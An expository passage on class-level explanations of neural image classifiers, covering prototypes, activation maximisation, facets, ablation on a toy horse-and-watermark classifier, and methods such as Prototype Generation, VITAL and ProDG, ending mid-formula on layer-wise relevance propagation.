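# Class-level explanations of neural network classifiers and the mechanisms behind their predictions

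## Class-level explanations, hidden units and mechanisms

A class-level explanation, also called a global explanation of the class, describes what makes a neural network assign inputs to a given class, across many inputs. For an image classifier and the class "horse", it might be a synthetic picture of a typical horse, a few typical predictions, or a list of features with a score for each. Such explanations are needed because training adjusts millions of numbers until the network labels example photographs correctly, and nobody writes down the rules that result.

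A network can assign the same label through different mechanisms. It may label some photographs "horse" because of the animal's shape, and others because of a watermark that appears on many horse pictures in the training data. A single summary of the class may then blend these mechanisms or omit one. How likely this is depends on how the summary is produced and how the network processes the image, so both need careful explanation before we discuss any method.

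### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The numbers pass through a stack of layers, each made of many small computing units. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that a unit multiplies the outputs of earlier units by weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. Training sets the weights. A common choice of function is the ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

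A hidden unit is a unit in a layer between the input and the output, and its activation is its value on a particular image. Convolutional layers apply the same weights at every position in the image, and people often treat the resulting grid of values, called a channel, as one unit. The last layer has one output per class, whose value is the class's logit, a raw score that can be any real number. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest logit becomes the label. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) studied a network trained on 1.3 million photographs, whose last two hidden layers have 4,096 units each and are followed by 1,000 logits.

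Researchers can inspect every one of these numbers, but it is hard to know which of them mattered and what, if anything, they represent. It helps to treat the activations of one layer as a point in a space with one axis per unit, as *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) does. A concept is then a feature that people can describe, such as "feather" or "red colour", and that researchers have matched to a single unit, a direction in that space (a fixed mixture of units) or a larger subspace. Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any reusable piece of information in the network, including pieces that people have no name for.

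### One prediction, one class, one unit

A local explanation accounts for one prediction on one input, such as why a model classified a particular photograph as "horse". It usually comes from an attribution method, which starts from the logit and works backwards through the layers to assign each pixel a share of the score, called its relevance. The method can also stop at a hidden layer and assign relevance to units or concepts. A unit's relevance can differ from its activation. For example, a unit for grass may be strongly active on a horse photograph even though the horse logit hardly depends on it. Dreyer and colleagues therefore build their summaries of a class from relevances rather than activations.

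A class-level explanation has to cover more than a local one. *GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which deals with networks that classify the nodes of a graph, describes the aim as finding the conditions under which the network assigns any input to the class. This includes inputs the network misclassifies. If it labels a cow "horse" because of a watermark, the watermark belongs in the explanation of "horse", even if it has little to do with horses. Local explanations also don't combine into a class-level one automatically. Somebody has to choose whether to average them, group them or pick a few, and the choice affects which information is kept.

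Explaining a hidden unit means finding out which inputs activate it and what later computation depends on it. Hidden units aren't tied to particular classes. For example, a unit that responds to fur may contribute to the logits for horses, dogs and bears. A unit may also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features. Barez and colleagues add the condition that changing the unit's activation must affect the network's behaviour for each of these features. Explanations of units therefore don't correspond neatly to explanations of classes.

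### Four things called a prototype

Many class-level explanations consist of prototypes, items that stand for the class. The literature uses the word for at least four kinds of object.

In the oldest use, a prototype is a real example selected from the data. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, choose a small set of training examples for each class so that most members of that class, and few members of other classes, lie close to a chosen example. On 7,291 images of handwritten digits, their method picks sevens with and without a serif, and it picks more zeros than ones because people write zeros in more ways. They present this as the opposite of averaging, arguing that a few real cases can be easier to interpret than an optimal blend. Their prototypes summarise a data set and do not require a neural network. Armgaan and colleagues apply prototypes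 to a network by measuring closeness between its internal representations of the examples.

A prototype can also be a synthesised image. *Prototype Generation*, a method by Tagade and Rumbelow that *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes, adjusts the pixels of an image directly to maximise a class logit, with mild penalties on high-frequency noise. *ProDG* (2026) uses an image generator to produce prototypes for a trained network without access to the training data, which matters in places like hospitals where that data is inaccessible.

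Some classifiers have prototypes built in as learned components. ProtoPNet, the best-known design, learns a set of image patches for each class, compares regions of a new image with those patches, and computes the label from the similarity scores. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanation methods for computer vision, gives the example of a bird classified as a sparrow because its head resembles a stored sparrow head. This comparison is part of the classifier's computation, whereas selected examples and synthesised images are produced after the fact. However, *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) points out that a viewer who sees the patch may still not know whether its colour, texture or shape produced the match.

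Dreyer and colleagues use "prototype" in yet another sense, to mean a typical prediction. They take the training images of a class, compute how much relevance each concept received in each prediction, and cluster the resulting lists of numbers. The centre of each cluster is a prototype. It describes one way of arriving at the label, which for a flamingo might be high relevance for "feather" and "red colour" and some for "water". Since the centre is an average, it may not match any training image, so they show the nearest real one as an illustration. Readers can't tell from a photograph captioned "prototype" whether it is a selected example or represents a cluster of predictions.

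### Mechanisms, facets and decision strategies

A mechanism is the set of internal parts, with their interactions, that causally produces an output on a given set of inputs. None of the objects above meets this definition yet. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, require a continuous chain of steps from cause to outcome and don't accept a statistical correlation in its place. Suppose a grass unit is active on nine out of ten horse photographs, but switching it off leaves every horse logit unchanged. The unit carries information that correlates with horses but plays no part in the mechanism. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat the gap between the information a network represents and the information it uses as one of the main places where interpretability researchers draw conclusions too quickly.

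The standard test is ablation, which means switching off part of a network, or replacing its activation, to see what changes. Barez and colleagues call a part necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the part is removed, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that part is active. Ablation also tests an explanation's faithfulness, or how well it matches what the network computes. If the explanation is faithful, removing the features it ranks highest should lower the network's confidence. Even when ablating a part changes the network's behaviour, the result does not show what the part does. If a network stops recognising horses when a unit is removed, that unit might detect a horse's outline, or it might only lower the logit for "cow". Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role.

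A facet is a kind of input, one among the several kinds that activate the same unit or class output. The term goes back to Nguyen and colleagues, whose "grocery store" output is high for rows of produce and also for a shopfront seen from the car park. Facets differ from the unrelated features of a polysemantic unit in that a person can see why they belong together, and that is partly a matter of judgement. (Nguyen and colleagues mention a face unit that responds to human faces and to lion faces.)

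A decision strategy is a pattern of relevance shared by a group of predictions of one class. It is closer to the mechanism than a facet is, because relevance is meant to measure what the logit depended on. But relevance is computed by an attribution method, and Barez and colleagues note that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

A network can use one mechanism for several facets of a class, or several mechanisms within one facet. Photographs of red and green peppers are two facets of "bell pepper", but a network that ignores colour could recognise both with the same outline detector. Two photographs of a horse in a field may look alike at a glance, even though a faint mark in the corner of one gives the network a second way to reach the label.

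### A horse classifier with two routes

A toy case makes the differences exact. Let a network have two hidden units that take only the values 0 and 1. Unit *s* is on when the image contains a horse's shape, and unit *w* is on when it contains a certain watermark. The horse logit is

4 · max(*s*, *w*) − 2,

and the network labels an image "horse" when the logit is above zero. If either unit is on, the logit is 2. If both are off, it is −2. The watermark is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is no part of what the label means. Real networks learn such things, watermarks included.

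Suppose that, of 100 horse photographs, 70 turn on only the shape unit, 20 turn on only the watermark unit, and 10 turn on both. The network labels all 100 correctly, so its accuracy doesn't reveal a problem.

The simplest class-level summary is the average activation. The shape unit is on in 80 images and the watermark unit in 30, so the average is (0.8, 0.3), which no single image could have. Putting these values into the formula gives a logit of 1.2, lower than that of any of the 100 images. A class in which 50 images had only the shape, none had only the watermark, 30 had both and 20 had neither would have the same average, but the network would misclassify 20 of its images. Examples selected in the manner of Bien and Tibshirani would summarize the class better if there were at least two, since a single example would most likely show a horse without a watermark.

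Ablation reveals the routes to the prediction. With *w* set to 0 everywhere, the network misclassifies the 20 images that have only a watermark. With *s* set to 0, it misclassifies 70. It misclassifies the 10 images with both features only when both units are set to 0. So although 30 images contain the watermark, ablating *w* alone changes the prediction for only 20 of them.

These counts also depend on which value replaces the ablated unit's activation. Barez and colleagues list several in use, including zero and the unit's mean activation. Setting *s* to its mean of 0.8 over the horse images gives the 70 shape-only photographs a logit of 1.2, so no image loses its label. Setting *w* to its mean of 0.3 lowers the logit of the 20 watermark-only photographs to −0.8, and they lose their label. By this test, the watermark matters and the shape doesn't, even though the network classifies 70 of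 the 100 images by shape alone.

### When the evidence adds up

If the network added the two units instead of taking the larger, with everything else unchanged, the logit would be 4(*s* + *w*) − 2. An image with one feature would still get 2 and an image with neither would still get −2, but an image with both would now get 6. The two versions would give the same label to every image, among these 100 photographs or any others, and would still agree if the same unit were set to zero in both.

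| Units on | Images | "Max" logit: intact / *w* off / *s* off | "Sum" logit: intact / *w* off / *s* off |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* only | 70 | 2 / 2 / −2 | 2 / 2 / −2 |
| *w* only | 20 | 2 / −2 / 2 | 2 / −2 / 2 |
| both | 10 | 2 / 2 / 2 | 6 / 2 / 2 |

The two versions differ only in the last row. In the "max" network, removing the watermark from an image that has both features changes nothing. In the "sum" network, it lowers the logit by 4 points, but the label stays the same because enough evidence remains. Averaged over the 100 images, ablating *w* lowers the logit by 0.8 in the "max" network and 1.2 in the "sum" network, ablating *s* lowers it by 2.8 and 3.2, and ablating both lowers it by 4.0 and 4.4. In the "sum" network, the separate losses add up exactly to the joint loss. In the "max" network, they add up to only 3.6. The missing 0.4 comes from the 10 images on which ablating either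 unit alone has no effect because the other is still active.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call the two arrangements OR gates and ADDER gates. An OR gate keeps its full effect as long as one input remains, while an ADDER gate loses some effect with each input removed. Their work is on language models, but the same logic applies to classifiers. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) adds that what a test of an OR gate reveals depends on the test's direction. Knocking out one of two active inputs has no visible effect, but switching on either input when both are off does.

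A network can use different mechanisms for different images, or it can have two mechanisms for the same image, and these situations are easy to confuse. The network uses one mechanism for the 70 shape-only images and another for the 20 watermark-only images. On each of these images, one unit is both necessary and sufficient for the label, so someone who sorted the images into the right groups could explain each group separately. In the "max" network, each of the 10 remaining images has two sufficient mechanisms. Sorting can't separate them because both are present in the same image, and ablating one unit at a time makes each look dispensable. In the "sum" network, either unit is still sufficient for the label of such an image, but neither is sufficient for its logit of 6, so it seems more natural to describe them as two contributions to one total. Any claim that an image has "two mechanisms"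 should therefore state which output it is about.

Decision strategies group the same images differently. One simple attribution method multiplies each activation by the slope of the logit with respect to it. In the "sum" network this gives relevances (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4) for *s* and *w*, so two routes produce three patterns. In the "max" network the slope is undefined when both units are on, and its value has to be set by a software convention. If the convention gives the whole slope to *s*, the 10 images become indistinguishable from the 70. The relevances also depend on the network's wiring. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes that a network can build an OR gate on binary inputs as 1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y*). Replacing the maximum with this gate leaves each image's logits unchanged, but the slope becomes zero on all 100 horse photographs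 (taking the slope of ReLU at zero as zero, the usual convention). The method would then assign no relevance to either the shape or the watermark.

A class-level explanation could also be a rule. Armgaan and colleagues write one condition for each selected example and join the conditions with "or", which here would give "horse if the shape or the watermark is present". This rule includes both routes and correctly predicts the network's label for every image, including a watermarked cow. But it is equally correct for the "max" and "sum" networks, so a reader who has only the rule can't tell whether removing the watermark from a photograph with both features would weaken the evidence for "horse" or leave it unchanged.

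## Synthesising typical inputs for a class

One way to explain a class is to generate an image of it. A program starts from random pixels and changes them until the network gives the image a very high logit for the class. This method needs only the trained network, and the image may contain features that nobody would have thought to look for, such as a watermark. However, a single image then has to represent everything the network assigns to the class.

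### Maximising a logit

Researchers call this search activation maximisation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, states the problem for any unit: with the weights fixed, find the input on which the unit's activation is highest. For a class output, and with a correction term that most later methods include, the problem is

x* = arg max [ z(x) − R(x) ],

where x is an image, z(x) is the logit of the class, and R(x), the regulariser, is a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural.

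Backpropagation, which computes the slopes used in training, can also compute the slope of the logit with respect to each pixel. The program changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises z(x) − R(x), recomputes the slopes and repeats, usually for hundreds of steps. The search uses the logit rather than the probability because the researcher wants evidence for "horse", and the probability of "horse" can also rise when the logits of other classes fall.

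Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the technique in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, while comparing ways to interpret units in the upper layers. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied it to class outputs in 2013, as Nguyen and colleagues recount. Nguyen and colleagues also note that in the 2009 report, searches from different random images usually ended at the same picture. Repeating the search is therefore a poor way to find a second facet of a class with several mechanisms.

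Without a regulariser, the search produces an image that looks like coloured static, but the network classifies it with great confidence. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and photographs make up a tiny part of the space of possible images. Training shapes the network's behaviour on photographs. On other images, thousands of very small changes to the colour values can add up to a very large logit without forming any object.

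Regularisers keep the search near images that people can interpret. Total variation, a common choice, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels while allowing sharp edges. Jitter shifts the image slightly between steps so that a pattern can't depend on exact pixel positions. Even then, the search often produces several ostrich heads and no body, because the gradients that strengthen an existing ostrich also start new ones elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues reduce this by first producing a blurry object in the middle and then refining the central pixels more than the edges. Each technique builds in an assumption about what photographs look like, so the final image depends on the researcher's choices as well as the network.

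Even a perfect search would find only an input with the highest logit, which may not be typical of the class. In the "sum" version of the horse classifier, that input is a horse with a watermark, a combination found in only 10 of the 100 photographs. In the "max" version, a horse without a watermark already reaches the highest logit, and adding a watermark would not raise it.

### One picture for each facet

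Nguyen and colleagues suspected that many of the odd mixtures in synthesised images came from facets competing within one picture. If the network accepts red and green peppers, one corner of the image may develop towards red and another towards green. Their remedy, multifaceted feature visualisation, changes where the search starts:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through the network and record the 4,096 activations of the last hidden layer for each.
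2. Reduce each list to 50 numbers with PCA, which finds the directions along which the lists vary most.
3. Reduce the 50 numbers to two with t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a plane.
4. Divide the points on the plane into *k* clusters with k-means, which alternates between assigning each point to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its points. Nguyen and colleagues set *k* to 10.
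5. For each cluster, average the pixels of the 15 photographs nearest to its centre.
6. Run activation maximisation from that blurry average instead of from random pixels.

All ten runs use the same objective. The method relies on the logit having several separate peaks, so that a search starting near one stays there.

For "grocery store", the runs generated images of produce, the shopfront, and a scene with a cashier. For "bell pepper", they generated a single red pepper on a white background, a group of red ones, yellow ones, and green ones on the plant or on a cutting board. To check that the peaks were separate, Nguyen and colleagues started searches from blends of two photographs from different clusters. Most of these searches settled on one facet or the other rather than combining them.

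One of the bell pepper clusters contained stuffed peppers, but the search turned them into whole ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may never have learned to connect stuffing with the class, that whole peppers may be so common that the search drifts towards them from almost anywhere, or that the two facets may share too many details for the starting image to make a difference. Only the first explanation would mean that the network ignores stuffing, and one cannot tell from the ten pictures which is correct. With "fishing reel", a search that started from a picture containing a fish added more fish and no reels. Fish may therefore count as evidence for "fishing reel" in this network, which one could check by removing them from real photographs.

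The network scored two of the grocery store pictures highest for "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second. The regulariser and the starting image had kept the search close to real photographs of fruit on display, which are ambiguous to the network. So the network doesn't necessarily assign a picture to the class it was synthesised to represent.

The researcher chooses the number of pictures. With *k* = 10, the algorithm returns ten pictures whether a class has three facets or thirty, and Nguyen and colleagues call finding the right number an open question. The pictures also don't show how many photographs each one represents. When they show a single picture per class, Nguyen and colleagues use the largest cluster, but they warn that it may be large only because k-means could not divide it.

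The clusters also group photographs by their activations rather than by what the logit depended on. If watermarks appear on horses in every pose and setting, the watermarked photographs may be spread over all ten clusters. None of the ten starting images would then be biased towards the watermark.

Nguyen and colleagues applied the same steps to hidden units, using the 1,000 of 50,000 images that activated each unit most. They saw no distinct facets in the first two layers and increasingly varied ones from the third layer on. In the last two hidden layers, single pictures often combined different objects. One looked like a scuba diver merged with a turtle, and the images that activated the unit most also included whales and sharks. The unit might respond to "something underwater", or the clusters might have been too coarse to separate its facets. Two attribution methods didn't show which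 explanation was right. For another hidden unit, searches that started from a photocopier and from a truck both ended at a yellow dog, so starting from very different images doesn't guarantee finding different facets.

### Rewarding differences between pictures

Another approach is to synthesise several images together and reward differences between them. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) proposes doing this by adding a "diversity term" to the objective. For example, a dog classifier should recognise both close-ups of faces and wider views in profile, but optimisation usually yields just one extreme example.

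Vogt, in the seminar slides *feature visualisation*, writes the term out. For each image *a* in the batch, compute a table *G*ₐ whose entry for channels *i* and *j* is the product of their activations, summed over all positions in a layer. The table records which features occur together and discards where they occur. With a weight λ on the term, the program then maximises

Σₐ z(xₐ) − λ Σ cos(*G*ₐ, *G*_b), with the second sum over all pairs of different images,

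where cos is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 for tables with the same proportions and 0 for tables with no overlap.

This method requires no photographs or clustering, but it requires choosing a batch size and λ instead of *k*. If λ is too small, the images may all converge on the same facet. If it is large, the optimisation will produce images with lower logits whose differences have little to do with the class, such as changes in background texture. The batch also doesn't show how common each facet is, since a facet behind one photograph in a thousand can take up as much of the batch as a facet behind half of them.

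Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations*, argue that the set of images that strongly activate a unit is more informative than the single best one. They report that methods relying on varied starting points or random sampling underestimate how varied these images are, even for units in fairly low layers. The lack of facets that Nguyen and colleagues saw in the first two layers may therefore be partly due to their method.

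### Can a maximum explain ordinary predictions?

All of these methods assume that an image with an extreme score shows how the network handles ordinary photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) challenge that assumption in *Don't trust your eyes*, first by building networks for which it is false.

Take a unit *F* that responds to feathers and a unit *D* that responds to doughnuts. Train a small classifier *E* to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the images that arise during activation maximisation. This is easy, because the search starts from noise and its images look artificial throughout. Now replace *F* with a unit *A* that computes

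*A* = ReLU(*D* − *kE*) + ReLU(*F* − *k*(1 − *E*)),

where *k* is a very large number. For a photograph, *E* is 1, the first term vanishes and *A* equals *F*. During the search, *E* is 0, the second term vanishes and *A* equals *D*. Activation maximisation thus draws a doughnut for a unit that, on photographs, responds only to feathers.

Geirhos and colleagues inserted this circuit behind every class output of InceptionV1, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They could shuffle the pictures among the classes or, with a small modification, make them show the *Mona Lisa*. Falsifying every picture lowered accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a second standard classifier, ResNet-50, they made the pictures for all 512 units of one layer nearly identical without training a classifier. They did this by adding units that are inactive on natural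 images and switch on only at the much higher activations that the search produces, which left accuracy unchanged. They conclude that an outside auditor, such as a regulator, should not rely on such pictures when somebody else controls the network.

Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified InceptionV1, since an ordinary network is unlikely to contain a deliberate trick. If a synthesised cat explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. They measured this similarity with Spearman correlation, which ranks a layer's activations by size for each image and compares the rankings. They rescaled the results so that two photographs from the same class score 1 on average and two from different classes score 0. In about the first two thirds of the layers, images synthesised with the method of *Feature Visualization* scored close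 to 0, so a synthesised cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. The scores rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues call this a sanity check. Failing it counts against a method, but passing it doesn't prove that the method is sound.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit that remains even if the search is perfect. Suppose a method finds the exact images with the highest and lowest scores and reports both scores. A reader who guesses the midpoint for any other image will be wrong by at most half the range. No rule for predicting scores from the two images and their scores is guaranteed to do better. For any such rule and any network, there is another network with the same highest- and lowest-scoring images and the same two scores, on which the rule is wrong for some image by at least half the range.

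The reader can't even be sure whether a new image scores closer to the maximum or the minimum. The same holds for functions much simpler than neural networks, including convex ones. Guarantees are possible only under strong conditions, such as when the function is a straight line in a single variable.

For example, a reader who has only a picture of a plain horse can't tell whether the horse classifier is the "max" network or one that uses only the shape, with logit 4*s* − 2. Both networks have a highest score of 2 and a lowest score of −2, and a plain horse gets 2 from both. But a photograph with only the watermark gets −2 from the shape-only network and 2 from the "max" network.

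The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't establish that trained networks usually differ this much away from their maxima. Geirhos and colleagues still regard the pictures as useful for exploration, but they advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis and recommend viewing them alongside real examples.

### Prototype Generation and the path test

Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, respond by trying to synthesise images that pass the sanity check. Their program starts from random pixels and first adjusts them until all the logits are roughly balanced, so that no class has a head start. It then minimises

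*L* = −z(x) + *L*_hf,

where *L*_hf, the high-frequency loss, penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels. Before each evaluation of the logit, the program randomly scales, rotates and shifts the image. A fragile pattern that works in only one position gains little from this treatment, while an object that the network recognises at many sizes and angles keeps its score. The program changes the pixels directly over 512 steps, whereas the method in *Feature Visualization* adjusts the image's frequency components. Tagade and Rumbelow found that working with frequencies led to less representative pictures.

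To test the results, they generated prototypes for 11 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and recorded activations for 100 photographs of each. For every layer they computed the mean activation over the photographs and asked whether the prototype lay closer to that mean than individual photographs did. They measured closeness first by L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between activations. On average over the 11 classes, the prototype was closer in 55 of the 67 layers of ResNet-18 and in 150 of the 223 layers of InceptionV1. By Spearman correlation, it met the criterion in 38 of 67 layers and 147 of 224. The correlations averaged over all layers were:

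| Image whose activations are compared with the class mean | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated prototype | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photograph of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photograph of another class | 0.41 | 0.40 |

For three example classes in ResNet-18, the older method's pictures scored 0.33, 0.22 and 0.31, and the new method's scored 0.61, 0.53 and 0.54. By this measure, the older pictures were further from the class mean than an average photograph from another class. This supports both the criticism by Geirhos and colleagues and the claim that the new method improves on the older one.

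Part of the improvement comes from how Tagade and Rumbelow chose their settings. They tried 125 combinations of scaling, rotation and shifting and kept the one with the highest path similarity, the same measure they later used to judge the results. However, the choice of settings is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because they made it using the goldfish class, which is not one of the 11 test classes, and the best five combinations differed by only 0.004 in path similarity.

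Comparing with a mean is a more serious problem, because averaging 100 photographs removes what is particular to each, so a generic image can easily be closer to the average than any real photograph is. Geirhos and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing photographs with one another.

The definition of a prototype also uses the mean. Tagade and Rumbelow want an input that maximises the logit, keeps the activations close to natural ones and combines the representative features of most of the images that the network assigns to the class. Their formal criterion is that, in every layer, the prototype's activations should be closer to the class mean than those of any individual image. A prototype that represents most of the images can still omit a great deal. In the horse example, the mean activation of the two units was (0.8, 0.3). A plain horse, at (1, 0), has an L1 distance of 0.5 from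 this mean, while the photographs average 0.74 and those with only a watermark are 1.5 away. A plain horse therefore meets the formal criterion, even though it lacks the watermark that produced 20 of the 100 labels.

If half the photographs had only the shape and half only the watermark, the mean would be (0.5, 0.5) and every photograph would lie at a distance of 1 from it. The ideal prototype, judged by closeness to the mean, would activate both units at half strength, which none of the photographs does. In the "max" network its logit would be 0, too low for the label "horse". In practice the search maximises the logit, which would pull the image away from such a point, but testing closeness to the mean still wouldn't reveal that a class consists of two clusters. A diversity objective is one way to look for further facets. Tagade and Rumbelow used one in their entry to *The SaTML '24 CNN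 Interpretability Competition*, and warned that it needs larger batches and careful weighting when a class has many natural features.

Prototypes can still suggest hypotheses worth testing. In ResNet-18, the prototype for "academic gown" prominently showed a light-skinned face. Tagade and Rumbelow predicted that the network would recognise gowns less often on darker-skinned people, and collected 50 photographs for each group. Accuracy was 72.5% for lighter-skinned people and 60% for darker-skinned people. With samples of that size, chance alone would produce such a gap nearly one time in five. (The exact counts are also unclear, since 72.5% of 50 is not a whole number.)

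The evidence for a second prediction was clearer. The face was much weaker in the prototype for "mortarboard", which suggested that the network would confuse mortarboards with gowns when a face was visible. Accuracy was 92.3% on photographs of mortarboards without faces and 70.5% on those with faces, and the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25. These results supported the likely shortcut suggested by the synthesised image.

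Tagade and Rumbelow reply to the impossibility proof that test sets have the same weakness, because two networks that agree on every test image may differ on the next one. That is true, but a test set is a sample of the photographs people will use the network on. Accuracy on the test set therefore estimates accuracy on similar photographs with a margin of error that can be calculated, while a maximum comes with no such margin. Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledge that they haven't addressed fooling circuits, and they present prototypes as a supplement to test sets rather than a replacement.

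### Matching real activations instead of maximising

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) goes further and largely gives up maximisation. It synthesises an image whose activations have the same distribution as those of real photographs. For a class, it uses about 50 random training photographs as references.

The program matches sorted activations separately in each channel. Suppose a channel has four positions, and two reference photographs produce the sorted activations (0, 0, 1, 5) and (0, 0, 3, 3). Their average, (0, 0, 2, 4), provides the target values. If the image being generated has activations (7, 1, 0, 2) in that channel, the program assigns the largest target to the largest activation, the second largest to the second largest, and so on, giving (4, 0, 0, 2). It then changes the pixels to reduce the squared differences, summed over channels and over several layers. An image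 with ten ostrich heads would have too many high activations in the "head" channels, so this loss discourages the repetition that activation maximisation tends to produce.

The VITAL images are much easier to recognise. Görgün and colleagues tested them with CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text. For ResNet-50, CLIP named the right class for 66.6% of the VITAL images, compared with 69.1% of real photographs. The figure was 29.9% for DeepInversion, an earlier method that combines the logit with activation statistics. It was 12.9% for MACO, a 2023 method that fixes the strength of each frequency in the image and optimises only the phases.

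In one study, 58 participants rated how well pictures fitted a class name and how well pictures of hidden units fitted real images that activate those units, and described pictures in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The median similarity between the descriptions and the true class was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods. In a second study, 42 participants answered multiple-choice questions. For class outputs, they were always right with VITAL and DeepInversion, and right 92.9% of the time with MACO. For hidden units, they were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL and 88.9% with MACO.

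However, a participant can correctly label a picture "espresso" because they already know what espresso looks like, without necessarily learning what the network relies on. This problem is worse for class pictures because their loss doesn't include the class logit. If most horse photographs contain grass and the network has a grass channel, the program will draw grass whether or not the horse logit depends on that channel.

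Görgün and colleagues can correct for this by weighting each activation by its relevance to the output, as they do for hidden units. When they tried this on the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the stem disappeared and only the cap and its colouring remained. They describe the choice as a trade-off between pictures people can interpret and faithfulness to the network's reasoning. Their main class pictures leave out the relevance weighting.

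The reference photographs strongly influence the result. When Görgün and colleagues mixed 20 images from outside the class into the reference set, CLIP's accuracy on the synthesised pictures dropped from 66.6% to 47.3%. ResNet-50 still assigned 99.9% of these pictures to the intended class, so the network's own label is a weak check on what a picture contains.

Averaging the references also blends mechanisms. If 10 of the 50 photographs have a watermark that raises some channel to 5, and the channel stays at 0 for the rest, the target for its peak is 1. The program would then optimise towards a whole horse with a watermark at a fifth of its usual strength. Görgün and colleagues work around this for three classes by dividing the training photographs into ten clusters and drawing one picture from the 50 photographs nearest to each cluster's centre. The pictures covered different parts of each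 class, but the researcher still sets the number of clusters, as in the method of Nguyen and colleagues.

### Using an image generator

VITAL needs photographs of the class. *ProDG* does without them by relying on FLUX, a generator that turns text into images, and it produces prototypes for channels instead of for whole classes. It first rotates the space of the network's final features, multiplying the activations by an orthogonal matrix *U*, so that each new channel is a mixture of the old ones. A search then looks for a rotation, and for a text prompt for each new channel, that give high purity:

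purity = *Z*_c / ‖*Z*‖,

where *Z*_c is the channel's highest activation anywhere in the image and ‖*Z*‖ is the length of the list of all channel activations at that position. A purity of 1 means that no other channel is active there. The program alternates between improving the rotation and improving the prompts. Each prompt starts from the name of a class, a penalty keeps it close to that name, and a diversity loss compares two generated images per channel and discourages them from being alike.

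To explain a prediction, the program selects the channels that contribute most to the predicted class and shows the generated images for each. One class can thus have several prototypes, and different classes can share them, so unrelated routes are less likely to merge into one picture. In a user study, participants chose explanations that started from the most strongly activated class names over ones that started from random names 73% of the time on ImageNet, where guessing would give 50%. Participants also ranked *ProDG* against two methods that use real image crops. *ProDG* had the best average rank (1.85, where lower is better), followed by InfoDisent (1.95) and EPIC (2.20). The paper reports a significant difference from InfoDisent but none from EPIC, which is hard to reconcile with those ranks.

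*ProDG* claims guaranteed faithfulness because the final layer undoes the rotation, leaving every logit unchanged. This would be true of any rotation, even a random one, so the guarantee covers the network's predictions but isn't evidence that the generated images describe its channels correctly. High purity doesn't ensure strong activation either, since a weakly active channel can score close to 1 if the others are inactive.

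The generator also adds content of its own. Görgün and colleagues object to such methods in general because a viewer can't tell which parts of a picture come from the classifier and which from the generator. *ProDG* acknowledges that its search may fail when a concept lies outside what the generator can draw. This is especially likely with shortcuts. To expose the watermark, the search would have to find a prompt that is close to some class name and happens to make FLUX draw that mark.

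## Grouping a class's predictions by the reasons behind them

A synthesised image shows one way to reach a high logit, which may not be how the network classifies any real photograph. Another approach explains individual predictions that the network has already made, groups similar explanations and describes each group. The class "horse" might get one description for photographs that the network recognises by shape and another for those it recognises by a watermark. The groups depend on what the clustering algorithm compares.

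### Inputs, activations and relevance

Clustering the photographs themselves groups them by colour and composition, and a faint watermark changes too few pixels to affect the grouping. A program can instead cluster activations, as Nguyen and colleagues did to find their starting images, but the groups may then depend on features that have no effect on the logit.

Suppose the toy horse classifier had ten more hidden units that switch on for grass and don't influence the horse logit, and that half the photographs of each kind show grass. The activations for two shape-only photographs, one taken on grass and one in a stable, would have a squared distance of 10. For a shape-only and a watermark-only photograph that both show grass, the squared distance would be only 2. An algorithm looking for two clusters would therefore group the photographs by whether they show grass. If it compared relevances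 instead, the grass units wouldn't affect the distances, because their relevance is zero. The two shape-only photographs would then have a squared distance of 0, while the shape-only and watermark-only photographs, with relevances (4, 0) and (0, 4), would have a squared distance of 32.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, is an attribution method that divides each unit's relevance among the earlier units in proportion to what they contributed. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the rule as

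R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / Σ_k z_kj ) · R_j,

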